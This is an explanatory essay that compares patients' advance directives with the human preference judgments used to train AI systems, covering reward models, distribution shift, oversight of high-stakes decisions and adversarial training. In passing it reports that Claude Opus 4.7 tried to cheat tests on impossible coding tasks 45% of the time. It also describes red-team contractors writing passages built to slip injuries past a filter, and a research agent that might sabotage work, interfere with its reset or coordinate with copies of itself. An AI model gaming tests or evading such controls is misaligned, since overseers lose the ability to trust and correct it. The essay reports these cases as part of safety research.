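# How well people can specify their judgments in advance for AI training

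## Judging in advance and judging at the time

AI developers train their systems on human judgments collected before the systems act. Raters compare answers, and companies write down how a model should behave. The finished system then applies what it learned to decisions that nobody had considered when the judgments were made. A judgment given before the decision it should govern is an *advance judgment*. How well people can make advance judgments is an open question in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want. Medicine has faced a similar question for about fifty years, because patients write instructions for when they can no longer speak for themselves, and researchers have studied how well those instructions work.

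*Redefining the "Planning" in Advance Care Planning* (Sudore and Fried, 2010) mentions a patient with lung cancer who has refused in writing to be put on a ventilator, a machine that supports or replaces breathing through a tube in the windpipe. Later, the patient's heart suddenly fails, and the patient cannot get enough air. With a few days on a ventilator, the patient would probably survive this episode.

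The patient considered ventilation and refused it, so anyone who wants to use it now has to explain why that refusal does not apply. But the document does not give the patient's reason, and ventilation can mean very different treatments. *Literature Review on Advance Directives* (Wilkinson, Wenger and Shugarman, 2007) defines it to include both help through a short-term problem and prolonged support for people with irreversible respiratory failure. A patient who pictured dying slowly of cancer while attached to a machine has, in the same words, also refused three days of help for a failing heart. This patient might refuse those three days too, but the doctors cannot tell from the document.

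Stating in the directive when it applies may not help the doctors much. Directives often apply only when an illness is "terminal" or "irreversible", and Sudore and Fried note that physicians and families have trouble telling whether this is true of a patient. Here the cancer may well be terminal while the heart failure is reversible, so the doctors would also have to decide which illness the directive refers to.

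Asking the patient would settle this, but often the patient can't answer. Sudore and Fried write that up to 76% of patients will be unable to take part in some or all of their end-of-life decisions. The Institute of Medicine's *Dying in America* (2015) cites a figure of 70% among participants in a large American survey who died at 60 or older and faced treatment decisions in their last days. If the doctors follow the wording, they may let a patient who would have wanted treatment die of a treatable condition, but if they go by what they think its purpose was, they may put a ventilator on someone who meant exactly what they wrote.

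### How human judgments train an AI system

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in text from the internet. Following a user's instructions is a different task, so developers use human judgments to train the model to do it.

The recipe that made this affordable comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, who trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them the score. Such programs need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, far more than anyone could pay people to grade. So people watched pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A second program, the *reward model*, learned to predict their picks by giving every clip a score r, on this rule:

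P(a person prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the model predicts that people will pick each half the time, and if A scores two points higher, it predicts that they will pick A about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The game-playing program then practises with the reward model scoring it, and people have to look at less than 1% of what it does.

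Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the same idea on OpenAI's language model GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked batches of four to nine answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned from the rankings. The last step trained the language model on about 31,000 prompts without human labels. It rewarded answers that the reward model scored highly and penalised the language model for moving too far from its starting point. Contractors preferred the finished model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

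The reward model only roughly matched the judgments of the people it learned from. In a test that left some contractors out of the training data, reward models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by the contractors they had learned from and 70% of those made by the others. Two contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time.

Developers can also train without a reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed how to train a language model directly on the comparisons, by making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. People still have to judge the answers before this training. The paper left open how well a model trained this way performs on unfamiliar cases.

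Human ratings are no longer the only training signal, and for some tasks they hardly matter. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check an answer against a known solution (*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026). Developers also replace human raters with AI raters to save labour (*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, 2026). Where no automatic check exists, *JudgmentBench* (2026) names preference comparisons and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision. A rubric is a written list of criteria for a good answer, and it is also an advance judgment because the criteria exist before the answers do. Companies still pay people to make comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its paid workers.

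### When the new cases differ from the old ones

A reward model learns only from cases that people have judged. *Distribution shift* is a difference between a system's training cases and the cases it later handles.

Christiano and colleagues found an example in Pong, the video game in which two paddles bat a ball back and forth. Their usual method collected new comparisons between clips of play throughout training. As a test, they collected comparisons only at the start and let the program practise against a reward model built from those. Sometimes the program learned to avoid losing points but never learned to score, and the rallies went on without end. The comparisons were correct, because a separate program made them using the true score, but they covered only the program's early play, not its play after it had improved. Clips of a beginner probably differ mostly in whether the paddle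 misses the ball, so the reward model picked up only that part of the game.

So part of the shift comes from the training itself. The reward model predicts preferences well on the answers people saw but less well on the answers the trained system goes on to produce. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls this drop in accuracy a *reward-model generalization gap*. Developers can miss it because they tend to test a reward model on spare comparisons from the same collection. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) found the pattern in strong models that learned preferences from the labels of weaker ones. These models could appear successful on familiar data and still fail on other preference datasets.

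Judgments can carry over to kinds of prompts that were rare in training. More than 96% of the data that Ouyang and colleagues used was in English, yet their model could write a short story in French and answer questions about computer code. The same model failed on questions with a false premise. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. The researchers suspect that the training set held few prompts with false premises, but it also held few in French, so counting examples would not have shown which kind of prompt the model would fail on.

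In Pong, it helped to keep asking people for their judgments. *Online oversight* means that people judge the decisions that actually arise and developers feed those judgments back into training while the system is in use. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), a mathematical analysis, also supports collecting preferences on cases closer to those the system now produces, which can reduce the mismatch between those cases and the ones people have judged. When there is no time to ask people, developers have to rely on judgments collected earlier.

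### Three ways to leave guidance behind

People can guide a decision in advance by making comparisons, writing down principles, or naming someone to decide later. Medicine uses all three in *advance directives*, documents in which people state their treatment wishes, or name someone to decide, in case they lose the capacity to decide. Capacity here means being able to understand a treatment's benefits, risks and alternatives, and to make and communicate a choice. California gave such documents legal force in 1976, and other states followed.

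Advance directives are valuable partly as evidence of what a patient would want. Wilkinson and colleagues recount the case of Nancy Cruzan, who was in a persistent vegetative state after a car accident in 1983. Her parents believed she would not have wanted to live that way and asked the hospital to stop feeding her by tube. In 1990, the US Supreme Court held that she had a right to refuse treatment, but that a state could demand "clear and convincing evidence" that this was her wish.

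A comparison between two AI outputs is a *judged example*, a verdict on one case, usually given without reasons. Some advance directives work the same way. Wilkinson and colleagues describe how directives grew from simple requests into detailed forms on which patients accept or refuse treatments in hypothetical scenarios. A patient might clearly refuse ventilation in a scenario about advanced lung cancer. If that patient later develops heart failure, the doctor has to work out whether the refusal still applies. A reward model has to generalize in a similar way when it scores an answer unlike any that people ranked.

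The medical form of written principles is the *living will*, which records treatment preferences, goals, or the states of health a person would be willing to tolerate. AI companies now publish similar documents. OpenAI's Model Spec contains hard rules, defaults that users can change, and an order of authority for conflicting instructions. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models also has a few hard rules, but most of it explains what the model should weigh. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the document to a national constitution, which "cannot anticipate all possible cases", and adds that no training process can cover everything either. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, also accept that rules cannot anticipate every case, so they rely on the model's judgment, although this makes the model less predictable. For the patient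 with heart failure, a line such as "no machines that only prolong my dying" would have worked better than a bare refusal, provided the doctors agreed that the patient was not dying. But principles can become too general to help. Sudore and Fried warn that a wish "to maintain dignity" is often too broad to decide any single treatment.

A person can also choose who will judge a case instead of judging it in advance. A patient does this by appointing a health care agent, or *proxy*. If the patient has appointed nobody, a relative usually steps in. Wilkinson and colleagues use *surrogate* only for this default stand-in, but here it means anyone who makes medical decisions for a patient who cannot, as in Sudore and Fried. Unlike a document, a surrogate can listen to the cardiologist and learn that the problem is the heart and will probably pass. Many people in the field therefore think appointing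 an agent matters more than writing instructions. Agents also had wider support in American law in 2007, when every state recognised them but three had no statute authorising written instructions.

For an AI system, the nearest equivalent is a rule about whose instructions count and when to stop and ask. Askell and colleagues use *principals* for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it acts, and they want Claude to ask for clarification when a request is truly ambiguous. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) suggests handing a question back for further human deliberation when the answer depends on disagreements between people. Asking for clarification and handing a question back both assume that someone is available to answer.

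### How far the comparison with medicine goes

The comparison holds well on this point, because often no one is present to judge a case when it arises. The guidance was written earlier, and its author may be unreachable by then. Askell and colleagues observe that the companies that build products on Claude often do not follow its conversations in real time, and sometimes run it in automated pipelines with no human user. The contractors who trained OpenAI's model were even further removed, since they could not see where an answer would end up and had to guess from the prompt alone what the user had wanted.

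The comparison fails in one respect, because a directive records one person's judgment about their own body, while training data combines the judgments of many people, most of whom will never live with the result. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their data reflected the choices of paid contractors, instructions that the researchers wrote, and prompts from customers admitted from a waiting list whose first members were OpenAI employees. To save money, most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each, so the data mostly did not show where others would have disagreed.

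Pooling ratings can cancel out one rater's careless click, whereas a careless tick on a patient's form stays there. But when raters disagree because they value different things, their average may be a position that none of them holds. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes matching one principal's preferences from aggregating those of many, and criticises the habit of treating preferences as basic in either problem. Evidence from patients bears on the first problem, because it can show how well one person's earlier judgment stands in for a later one, but it offers little guidance on what a system should do when its raters disagree.

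The other difference favours AI. The patient cannot be consulted because they have lost capacity, while an AI system's principals are usually competent and reachable, and are left out of a decision mostly because asking them takes time and effort. They can therefore correct their earlier judgments. OpenAI has revised its Model Spec substantially since the first version in 2024, and Askell and colleagues call their document "a perpetual work in progress". Ouyang and colleagues point out that developers can repeat the cycle of comparisons and training as often as they like. The medical comparison is rather loose when a mistake does little harm, because people can see the bad answer and judge it afresh. It fits better when a single decision does harm that no retraining can undo.

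Even then, a system might wait. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* argues that for long-term safety, doing nothing and gathering more information is usually a safe fallback. The paper allows for exceptions, such as a driver whose brakes have failed and who must choose which way to swerve. The patient with heart failure is another exception, because leaving the ventilator off while the doctors look for more evidence amounts to carrying out the refusal.

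## Why irreversible decisions need guidance in advance

The doctors treating the patient with heart failure get one chance to decide about the ventilator. Mistakes in most decisions that AI systems make are easier to correct. When a chatbot gives a bad answer, someone can flag it, and the developer can retrain the system before it gives many more like it. People can judge difficult cases as they come up, so nobody has to foresee them. In 2021, Paul Christiano, who was first author on the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, made this argument mathematically, but it works only as long as no single decision can do much harm.

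### How retraining limits the damage

Christiano calls a situation *low-stakes* when people care very little about any small number of decisions and only want the system to do well on average over a long time. He measures the loss from a decision by how much worse it is than the choice of an *aligned* system, which does what people want from it. This comparison assumes that the system behaves ideally after the decision. People suffer the full loss if they can't repair the damage, but otherwise they lose only what the repair takes and whatever they miss out on in the meantime.

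The argument uses three quantities:

- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the most that any one decision can cost.
- k is the retraining delay, counted in decisions. A lesson from one decision starts to affect the system's behaviour k decisions later.
- T is the total number of decisions.

Christiano aims to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, within some fixed multiple of ρ × k × √T.

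The loss from each decision is measured assuming ideal behaviour afterwards, so these losses add up to the total loss without double counting, and it is enough to limit their sum. A single mistake loses at most ρ, but the system can repeat it for k decisions before retraining takes effect, losing up to ρk in total.

The √T comes from the way the system learns. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts the model a little after each case. If the adjustments are too small, the model takes a long time to get away from a bad starting point, but if they are too large, it overreacts to every new case. For well-behaved problems, the standard limit on the total loss adds these two costs together:

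total loss ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2

Here η is the size of the adjustments, D is the distance from the model's starting settings to the best fixed settings, and G is the strongest pull that a single case can have on the settings. Larger adjustments shrink the D term and increase the G term. The total is smallest when η = D/(G√T), where it equals DG√T. Quadrupling the number of decisions, T, doubles the total loss, so the loss per decision falls as decisions accumulate.

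Suppose the loss from a decision is at most 1, retraining takes 10 decisions to have an effect, and the system makes 10,000 decisions. The total loss is then on the order of 1 × 10 × √10,000 = 1,000, or 0.1 per decision. A system that got everything wrong would lose 10,000. After a million decisions, the loss per decision would fall to 0.01.

Now suppose that one of the 10,000 decisions can cause a loss of 1,000,000, while each of the others can still cause a loss of at most 1. Since ρ is the largest possible loss from a single decision, the formula gives a limit of 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or 1 billion. This is far more than the 1,009,999 that a system would lose by getting every decision wrong. With these numbers, it would take about 100 trillion decisions for the limit to fall below the worst possible loss. Faster retraining would not solve this, because even with k = 1 the limit would be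 100 million.

A *high-stakes decision* is a single decision whose harm later correction or retraining can't undo. A more careful calculation could treat such a decision separately, but it would still have to allow for the system getting it wrong. The system learns from its mistakes, but it would learn from this one only after the harm was done, so people have to provide any guidance beforehand.

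### What the argument takes for granted

The √T limit applies when the loss is *convex*, or roughly, shaped like a single bowl, so that going downhill from any point leads to the bottom. A neural network's loss has many dips, and training may settle in a poor one. Christiano concedes that he can't prove the limit for neural networks, but argues that the fair comparison is with the best system training can find, since poor training would hold back aligned and unaligned systems alike. This argument works only if an aligned system is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, and he accepts that any good alignment method would have to explain why this is true.

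Some proofs cover losses that are not convex, but they assume away much of the difficulty. Suggala and Netrapalli, in *Online Non-Convex Learning* (2019), study a method that repeatedly picks the settings that would have done best on all past cases, after adding some random noise. It finds these settings with an "oracle", a procedure assumed to always come close to the best answer. *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) makes a very similar assumption. Finding good settings is the purpose of training a neural network, so these proofs assume success at the step that is in doubt.

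This gap probably matters little in practice. Developers of a low-stakes system can check whether its average performance improves. The limit would be useless for a high-stakes decision even with a complete proof.

The argument also assumes that people judge every case correctly once it has arisen, which is a bigger problem. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, build on Christiano's limit to argue that a company could safely use an AI agent for research. They train the agent through debates between AI systems, with human judgments deciding who wins. Because this training will leave some errors, they add a term to the formula, making it ρk√T + ρεT, where ε is the share of decisions that the system still gets wrong after training. With ρ = 1, k = 10 and an error rate of 1%, the two parts grow like this:

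| Decisions (T) | Loss while learning (ρk√T) | Loss from remaining errors (ρεT) | Total per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.02 |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.011 |

Retraining gradually removes the loss from unfamiliar cases, but the loss per decision never falls below 0.01, because more cases don't correct a mistake that the judges keep making. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows that even a reward model with a low error rate on its training examples can lead to poor decisions, because the system trained with it can exploit its errors.

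Small decisions can also add up to a large harm. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. Things could still get steadily worse if people did not understand the steps. A personal research note, *low vs high stakes alignment*, gives a sharper example of a catastrophe with 100 preconditions, each harmless by itself.

Under Christiano's definition, the first 99 steps are harmless, because an ideal system would never take the last one. The hundredth step accounts for all the harm, so the situation was high-stakes all along. The definition classifies the case correctly, but a person who saw only the hundredth step might think it was as harmless as the others. The note suggests counting each precondition as a harm in its own right. That would make the situation low-stakes, but someone would have to know the preconditions in advance.

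Buhl and colleagues try to deal with this by limiting what an agent can do in one run. Their agent works in a sealed data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a research paper. The developers then reset everything. They want to show that sabotaging the research would take more bad actions than the agent could still take in one run after its training. Suppose a run has 10,000 actions, 0.1% of them are bad, and sabotage takes 50 bad actions. One run would contain about 10 bad actions, which is too few, but five runs working together would contain about 50. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that separate runs might coordinate without contact because they are copies of the same system.

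Before they switch the agent on, the developers have to estimate how many bad actions sabotage would take. So even the low-stakes argument needs one advance judgment, about the setting as a whole. Buhl and colleagues expect that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably not meet the low-stakes condition.

### Judging a random sample afterwards

People can't judge every decision when a system makes millions. Christiano's proposal, *counterfactual oversight*, is to judge a few at random. In *human in the counterfactual loop*, the system flips a biased coin for each decision on which it needs human feedback. The coin might land heads 0.001% of the time, or about 100 times in ten million decisions. If it lands heads, a person gives feedback, possibly long after the decision. Whether the coin lands heads or tails, the system acts on its prediction of what the person would say if asked.

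The system must not be able to predict how the coin will land, so that every decision has the same chance of becoming a training example. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* recommends the scheme because the training data would ideally be a random subset of the cases the system actually encounters. A system that did well on the judged decisions and badly on the rest would need some way to tell them apart. In the Pong experiment, the stand-in for human judges evaluated only early play, whereas a random sample taken throughout would have included the endless rallies.

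The scheme could let one person oversee a warehouse full of machines by reviewing a few decisions a day, and think about each decision for much longer than a machine can wait for an answer. The system may also need few examples. If it has heard someone say "Please be careful with those boxes", it can predict that the person would object to a plan that involves dropping them.

A random sample is good at finding common mistakes but often misses rare ones. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and people judge a random 1% of them. If 5% of the decisions are bad, the chance that all 100 judged decisions look fine is only about 0.6%. But if just one of the 10,000 is bad, the sample will miss it 99% of the time. People could be certain to find it by judging all 10,000 decisions afterwards, but that would be too late to prevent the harm. A hospital that reviewed some of its ventilator decisions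 could learn how often it misreads directives, which might help future patients but not the patient with heart failure.

Only the prediction part of the scheme could prevent a one-off disaster, since the system acts on what it predicts the person will say. That prediction is based on judgments of earlier cases. If the system has been trained on objections to dropped boxes, it may predict an objection to dropping a crate of glass, but it could easily be wrong about something less familiar. The random sample can't give much reassurance, because a system that predicts correctly 9,999 times out of 10,000 will nearly always pass the check.

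Developers could check dangerous decisions more often than routine ones. An early mathematical result in *online learning 3 adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes* gives an upper bound on the expected losses of a learner that does something like this. The proof requires an estimate of how often an ideal learner would sample each decision, and the estimate must never be too low. Someone or something therefore has to recognise a risky decision before the system makes it.

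### Looking for disasters before they happen

In 2016, Christiano had already proposed *learning with catastrophes*, a model for the high-stakes case. A catastrophe is an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once. His example is a self-driving car that speeds up to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian.

In this model, the system goes through a series of episodes. Each produces a transcript of what the system observed and did, and a reward between 0 and 1. During training, the developers can show any transcript to an overseer, such as a quality analyst, who says whether it is catastrophic. Developers can also invent transcripts, such as one with a pedestrian on a residential street, and train a driving system on the overseer's verdict before it has driven anywhere. Once the system is acting in the world, there is no time to ask the overseer,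 and a single catastrophic transcript counts as complete failure.

With unlimited access to the overseer, developers could search before each real episode for any situation in which the system would cause a catastrophe. If they found one, they would train the system on it and search again, letting the system act only when they could find no more. Christiano argues that this process would eventually finish, but searching every possible situation would take impossibly long. *Adversarial training* replaces the full search with an adversary, a person or program that tries to find situations where the system fails.

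Because the adversary can find the difficult case, people don't need to think of it themselves, but they do need to judge it correctly when they see it. If someone had asked the patient with lung cancer, "What if your heart fails and you need the ventilator for three days?", the patient could have answered without ever having thought of that possibility.

The model requires that the system have some way to behave that avoids catastrophe whatever happens, and that the overseer blame the system only for situations it could fairly be expected to handle. Christiano also expects that a powerful system could take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a human judge, so he thinks the overseer would eventually have to be a team of humans and AI systems that is more competent than the system in training.

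### What happened when researchers tried it

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) tested adversarial training on a deliberately simple task. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote the next one. Any sentence in which a character got hurt counted as a "catastrophe". The researchers, at the nonprofit Redwood Research, trained a second model to recognise and block those sentences.

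The overseers were mostly contractors, and the researchers had to define an injury for them. The definition covered any new injury to a living person or animal that was at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and any sign that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed. Illness and death also counted. A separate document gave more examples and covered borderline cases. Even for a task this simple, the researchers had to write rules before the overseers could label the data.

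The researchers first trained the filter on about 166,000 labelled passages. Then the contractors attacked it by writing passages that contained an injury but would get past the filter. The researchers used GPT-3 to paraphrase successful attacks and built a tool that suggested words to swap. In one passage that fooled the original filter, a character insists on being fine while a friend points at the character's hand and says it is the only one the character has left.

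Adversarial training made the filter harder to fool. The average time contractors needed to find a failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. But the filter did not improve on ordinary passages, where it missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after the training. To get the misses this low, the researchers had set the filter to be very cautious, so it also blocked about a quarter of the harmless passages. This did little harm in fiction, because the language model could write another sentence, and readers saw no clear drop in quality. Blocking harmless options this often would be a much bigger problem for a system that has to act.

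The researchers assumed that their overseers could recognise a catastrophe in any new example. Two labellers disagreed on about 0.39% of ordinary passages, but on 10.2% of adversarial ones. Some of this difference is expected because only 2.4% of the ordinary passages contained an injury and most were easy to label. Even so, the search for failures led to the cases where people's judgments were least reliable.

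A few months later the team was much less positive about the project. Daniel Ziegler, writing as dmz (2022), said in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the project "fell well short" of its target, a filter that never let an injury through. After publication, a colleague spent about 40 minutes with the tool and found a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The filter gave the passage a 0.10% chance of containing an injury.

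Part of the problem was that the contractors had been told to get the filter's score as low as possible while still including an injury, so they wrote passages that only just counted. The filter then had little chance to learn from obvious injuries in strange surroundings. Ziegler also suspected that it learned to spot the style of the attacks, which would make it look safer than it was. He still considered adversarial training one of the most promising approaches, and blamed some of the failure on small models and on updating the filter too rarely. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well a better-run attempt would do, but it shows that people can search hard for failures and still miss obvious ones.

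### What later work requires

Later mathematical work has looked at when a system can learn safely without a complete search. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, note that most learning methods with proven guarantees assume that every mistake is recoverable, and in effect try everything. They instead multiply together the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. If a system is 99.9% safe in each of 10,000 rounds, its chance of getting through all of them is less than 1 in 20,000. They prove that, in general, a system will almost certainly cause a catastrophe unless it constantly asks a mentor for help. In some settings, it can learn to ask less and less often. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, show that such a system can also earn high rewards.

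In *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), the system instead holds back unless a case falls inside a region there is reason to trust. The proof assumes that similar cases have similar outcomes and that new cases come from the same source as old ones. The second assumption rules out distribution shift, so the result does not cover the unforeseen cases that cause the most trouble. The approach also requires that holding back be safe, which it isn't for the patient who can't breathe.

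Buhl and colleagues suggest judging a system's possible actions before it carries any out. The system could propose many candidates and use only one that passes. They think this would reduce the harm without fully solving the problem, and they are "far from confident" that it will work. The approach also depends on having a reliable judge available before the system acts.

### Tasks that have to go right the first time

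Some high-stakes decisions are about AI systems themselves. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research on making AI safe. Each generation of agents helps assess the safety of the next by estimating how likely it is that the new agent is not secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If the assessment is too optimistic, a company may deploy a dangerous agent before anyone notices the mistake.

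Science usually recovers from its mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and they gave up the idea after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Their mistake did no serious harm in the meantime. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research lacks such safe opportunities for correction, so agents must learn to do the most important tasks well the first time.

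People judge many of those tasks badly. Nobody can safely put an advanced agent in a position to cause a disaster just to see what it does, so researchers have to test something else, such as whether it answers questions honestly, and then decide how much the result tells them about the dangerous situation. They also have to combine evidence that may share a hidden flaw. Ten papers may suggest that an agent is safe, but if they all depend on the same mistaken theory of how agents behave, they offer much less reassurance than ten independent results.

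Agents already make serious mistakes on difficult work. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. They could count these attempts because the cheating was fairly easy to catch. The paper's greater concern is errors that reviewers miss. Training on human approval could make these errors more common because it rewards work that looks right to reviewers.

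Online oversight does not solve this problem. Bowkis and colleagues are fairly optimistic that continued training can help agents handle new kinds of cases, but it can't correct a judgment that people get wrong every time. It also can't help with the decision to deploy a dangerous agent, because the harm may be done before there is any feedback.

Two proposed approaches both rely on human judgments made before an irreversible decision. Researchers could break a difficult question into parts that people can judge more reliably, although some parts may still be hard and someone has to combine the answers. Or they could train agents on easier tasks, such as predicting the results of honesty tests that researchers have already run. An agent might become very good at predicting results and still be bad at designing a test that would expose a dishonest system. Researchers would have to decide whether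 the skill carries over before they could check.

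## When an earlier judgment still counts

If people have to give guidance before an irreversible decision arises, whoever relies on it later has to work out whether it still holds. The doctors treating the patient with heart failure might say the written refusal is valid if it matches what the patient wants. "What the patient wants" can mean at least three things, which sometimes lead to opposite decisions.

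### Three standards for a valid judgment

Under a *contemporary* standard, an advance judgment is valid if it matches what the person would say when the decision arises. Under an *informed* standard, it has to match what they would say after learning the relevant facts and having time to think. Under a *welfare* standard, it has to lead to what is good for them, even if they would disagree.

Suppose the patient can still speak. They are frightened and gasping, and they push the mask away and say no. They would say yes if a cardiologist could explain that the ventilator would probably come off within days and they had an hour to think, because they want to meet a grandchild due next month. But the cancer has reached the spine, and the extra weeks will be so painful that the patient might be better off without them. If so, the written refusal is valid under the contemporary and welfare standards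 but not the informed one. If drugs could control the pain, it would be valid only under the contemporary standard.

The law has its own versions of these standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes the orthodox legal view, under which a surrogate should follow an advance directive if there is one. Otherwise the surrogate should use *substituted judgment*, choosing what the patient would have chosen if able to decide. A surrogate who knows too little about the patient to do that should choose what is in the patient's *best interests*.

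Substituted judgment falls somewhere between the contemporary and informed standards, because it keeps the patient's own values but supposes the patient is free of the illness that stops them from thinking. Best interests is a welfare standard. It has traditionally covered general goods such as comfort and freedom from pain, but the encyclopedia entry argues that it should also reflect what the particular patient cares about.

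The contemporary standard is the easiest to test because researchers can ask the same people the same question twice. However, someone who misunderstands the question in the same way both times will pass. The informed standard would catch that mistake, but nobody can observe the answers it depends on. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers two ways for developers to find out what a person truly wants. They could correct the person's answers for every bias or put the person in an unbiased state of mind. The paper regards both as unachievable.

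### Six ways to fail

An advance judgment can go wrong for quite different reasons:

- It is silent on the case. A form covers ventilators and feeding tubes, and the patient needs dialysis.
- Its words cover the case, but its author had another one in mind. The patient who refused ventilation may have been picturing only a slow death from cancer.
- The person has changed. A mother who wanted every possible treatment while her children were small no longer wants it now that they have grown up.
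- The answer was partly noise. A rater prefers answer A on Monday and answer B on Thursday, having learned nothing in between.
- The person misimagined the situation. Someone who was sure that life in a wheelchair would be unbearable finds that it isn't.
- Someone misreads it. A doctor takes "no heroic measures" to rule out antibiotic tablets.

If a person gives a different answer a year later, they may have changed their mind, been answering more or less at random, or found out what the situation is really like. The new answer alone doesn't show which, and the remedies differ. Averaging several answers reduces the randomness, and asking again shortly before the decision picks up a change of mind. Neither helps a person who imagines the situation wrongly, because they will make the same mistake each time until they are in it.

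The person may not be able to say which has happened. At a 2004 session of the US President's Council on Bioethics, *Bioethical Issues of Aging II*, the law professor Rebecca Dresser said that many older people whose treatment preferences had changed did not know it. They would have no reason to update their directives.

Dresser also described a study in which dialysis patients completed directives about what they would want if they developed advanced dementia. Only about a third of the patients wanted doctors to follow the directives strictly. Another third wanted their families and doctors to have some leeway, and the rest wanted them to ignore the directive. So a directive can record a preference accurately and still mislead doctors, because the patient never meant it to be binding. Ratings of AI outputs don't usually record how strictly the rater wants them followed either.

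A change in the person differs from the other failures because the earlier judgment may have been accurate when the person gave it. Someone has to decide whether the person's earlier or later self has authority. Philosophers have debated this mostly in discussions of dementia.

### Dworkin's case for the earlier self

*Advance Directives* (Carter, 2022) retells the story of Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik met when he was a medical student. Margo painted the same picture every day, read a mystery novel in seemingly random order, and did not appear to remember people's names. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked readers to imagine that Margo, before her illness, had signed a directive refusing lifesaving treatment if she developed dementia, and that she now needs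 such treatment.

Dworkin concluded that her doctors should let her die. He had already made the main argument in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), where he starts by asking why we let competent adults make choices that are bad for them. One answer, which he calls the *evidentiary* view, is that people generally know their own interests best. He rejects it because we also respect choices that people themselves think are bad for them. Many smokers would prefer not to smoke, and a patient may turn down a treatment so that someone else can have it. Dworkin prefers the *integrity* view, that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives by their own values, even if some of them waste the chance.

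The next premise is that people with serious dementia have lost this ability. Dworkin means a general capacity to see a decision as part of a whole life, which is different from being able to understand a particular question. Someone who has lost it still has a right to good care, but their present choices no longer have the authority of autonomous ones. Before the illness, they had this capacity and could use it to decide how their life should end. Dworkin thinks respecting autonomy means protecting that decision, because people who dread being kept alive with dementia are usually worried about how it would affect the character of their whole life.

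A later wish normally cancels an earlier one, so Dworkin has to explain why Margo's present wishes don't cancel her directive. He uses the example of a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. The man then needs blood and begs for it. Dworkin says that the doctors should give it to him if he is in his right mind, but that doing so would violate his autonomy if an accident has temporarily deranged him and he will be appalled, once he recovers, to learn that he had a transfusion.

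For Dworkin, the deranged man's plea doesn't override his earlier decision because he was in no condition to change his mind. The expected regret isn't the reason, since Dworkin would give blood to a clear-headed man who pleaded for it, even if everyone was sure that he would regret it the next day. Margo is in no condition to change her mind either, so on this argument her directive would stand even if she pleaded to live. Dworkin accepts that this would outrage many people. He allows that there may be good reasons to treat her anyway, but insists that doing so would violate her autonomy.

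In *Life's Dominion*, Dworkin added that dying would also be better for Margo, so the welfare standard supports the directive too. He distinguished *experiential* interests, such as enjoying a painting session, from *critical* interests, which concern what a person thinks makes their life a good one. A critical interest can be satisfied without the person feeling it. If a sailor loved his wooden boat, it makes sense to preserve it for his sake after he dies. Dworkin thought that Margo's old interest in avoiding a degrading end likewise remains hers, although she no longer understands it.

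Dworkin's argument applies only where there was "an actual past decision contemplating the circumstances the patient is now in". He says that it is not enough for a choice to fit the patient's general character. The refusal of ventilation would have this authority only if the patient had considered something like a short, treatable episode. The argument does not support following a directive that doesn't address the patient's situation, or whose author had another case in mind.

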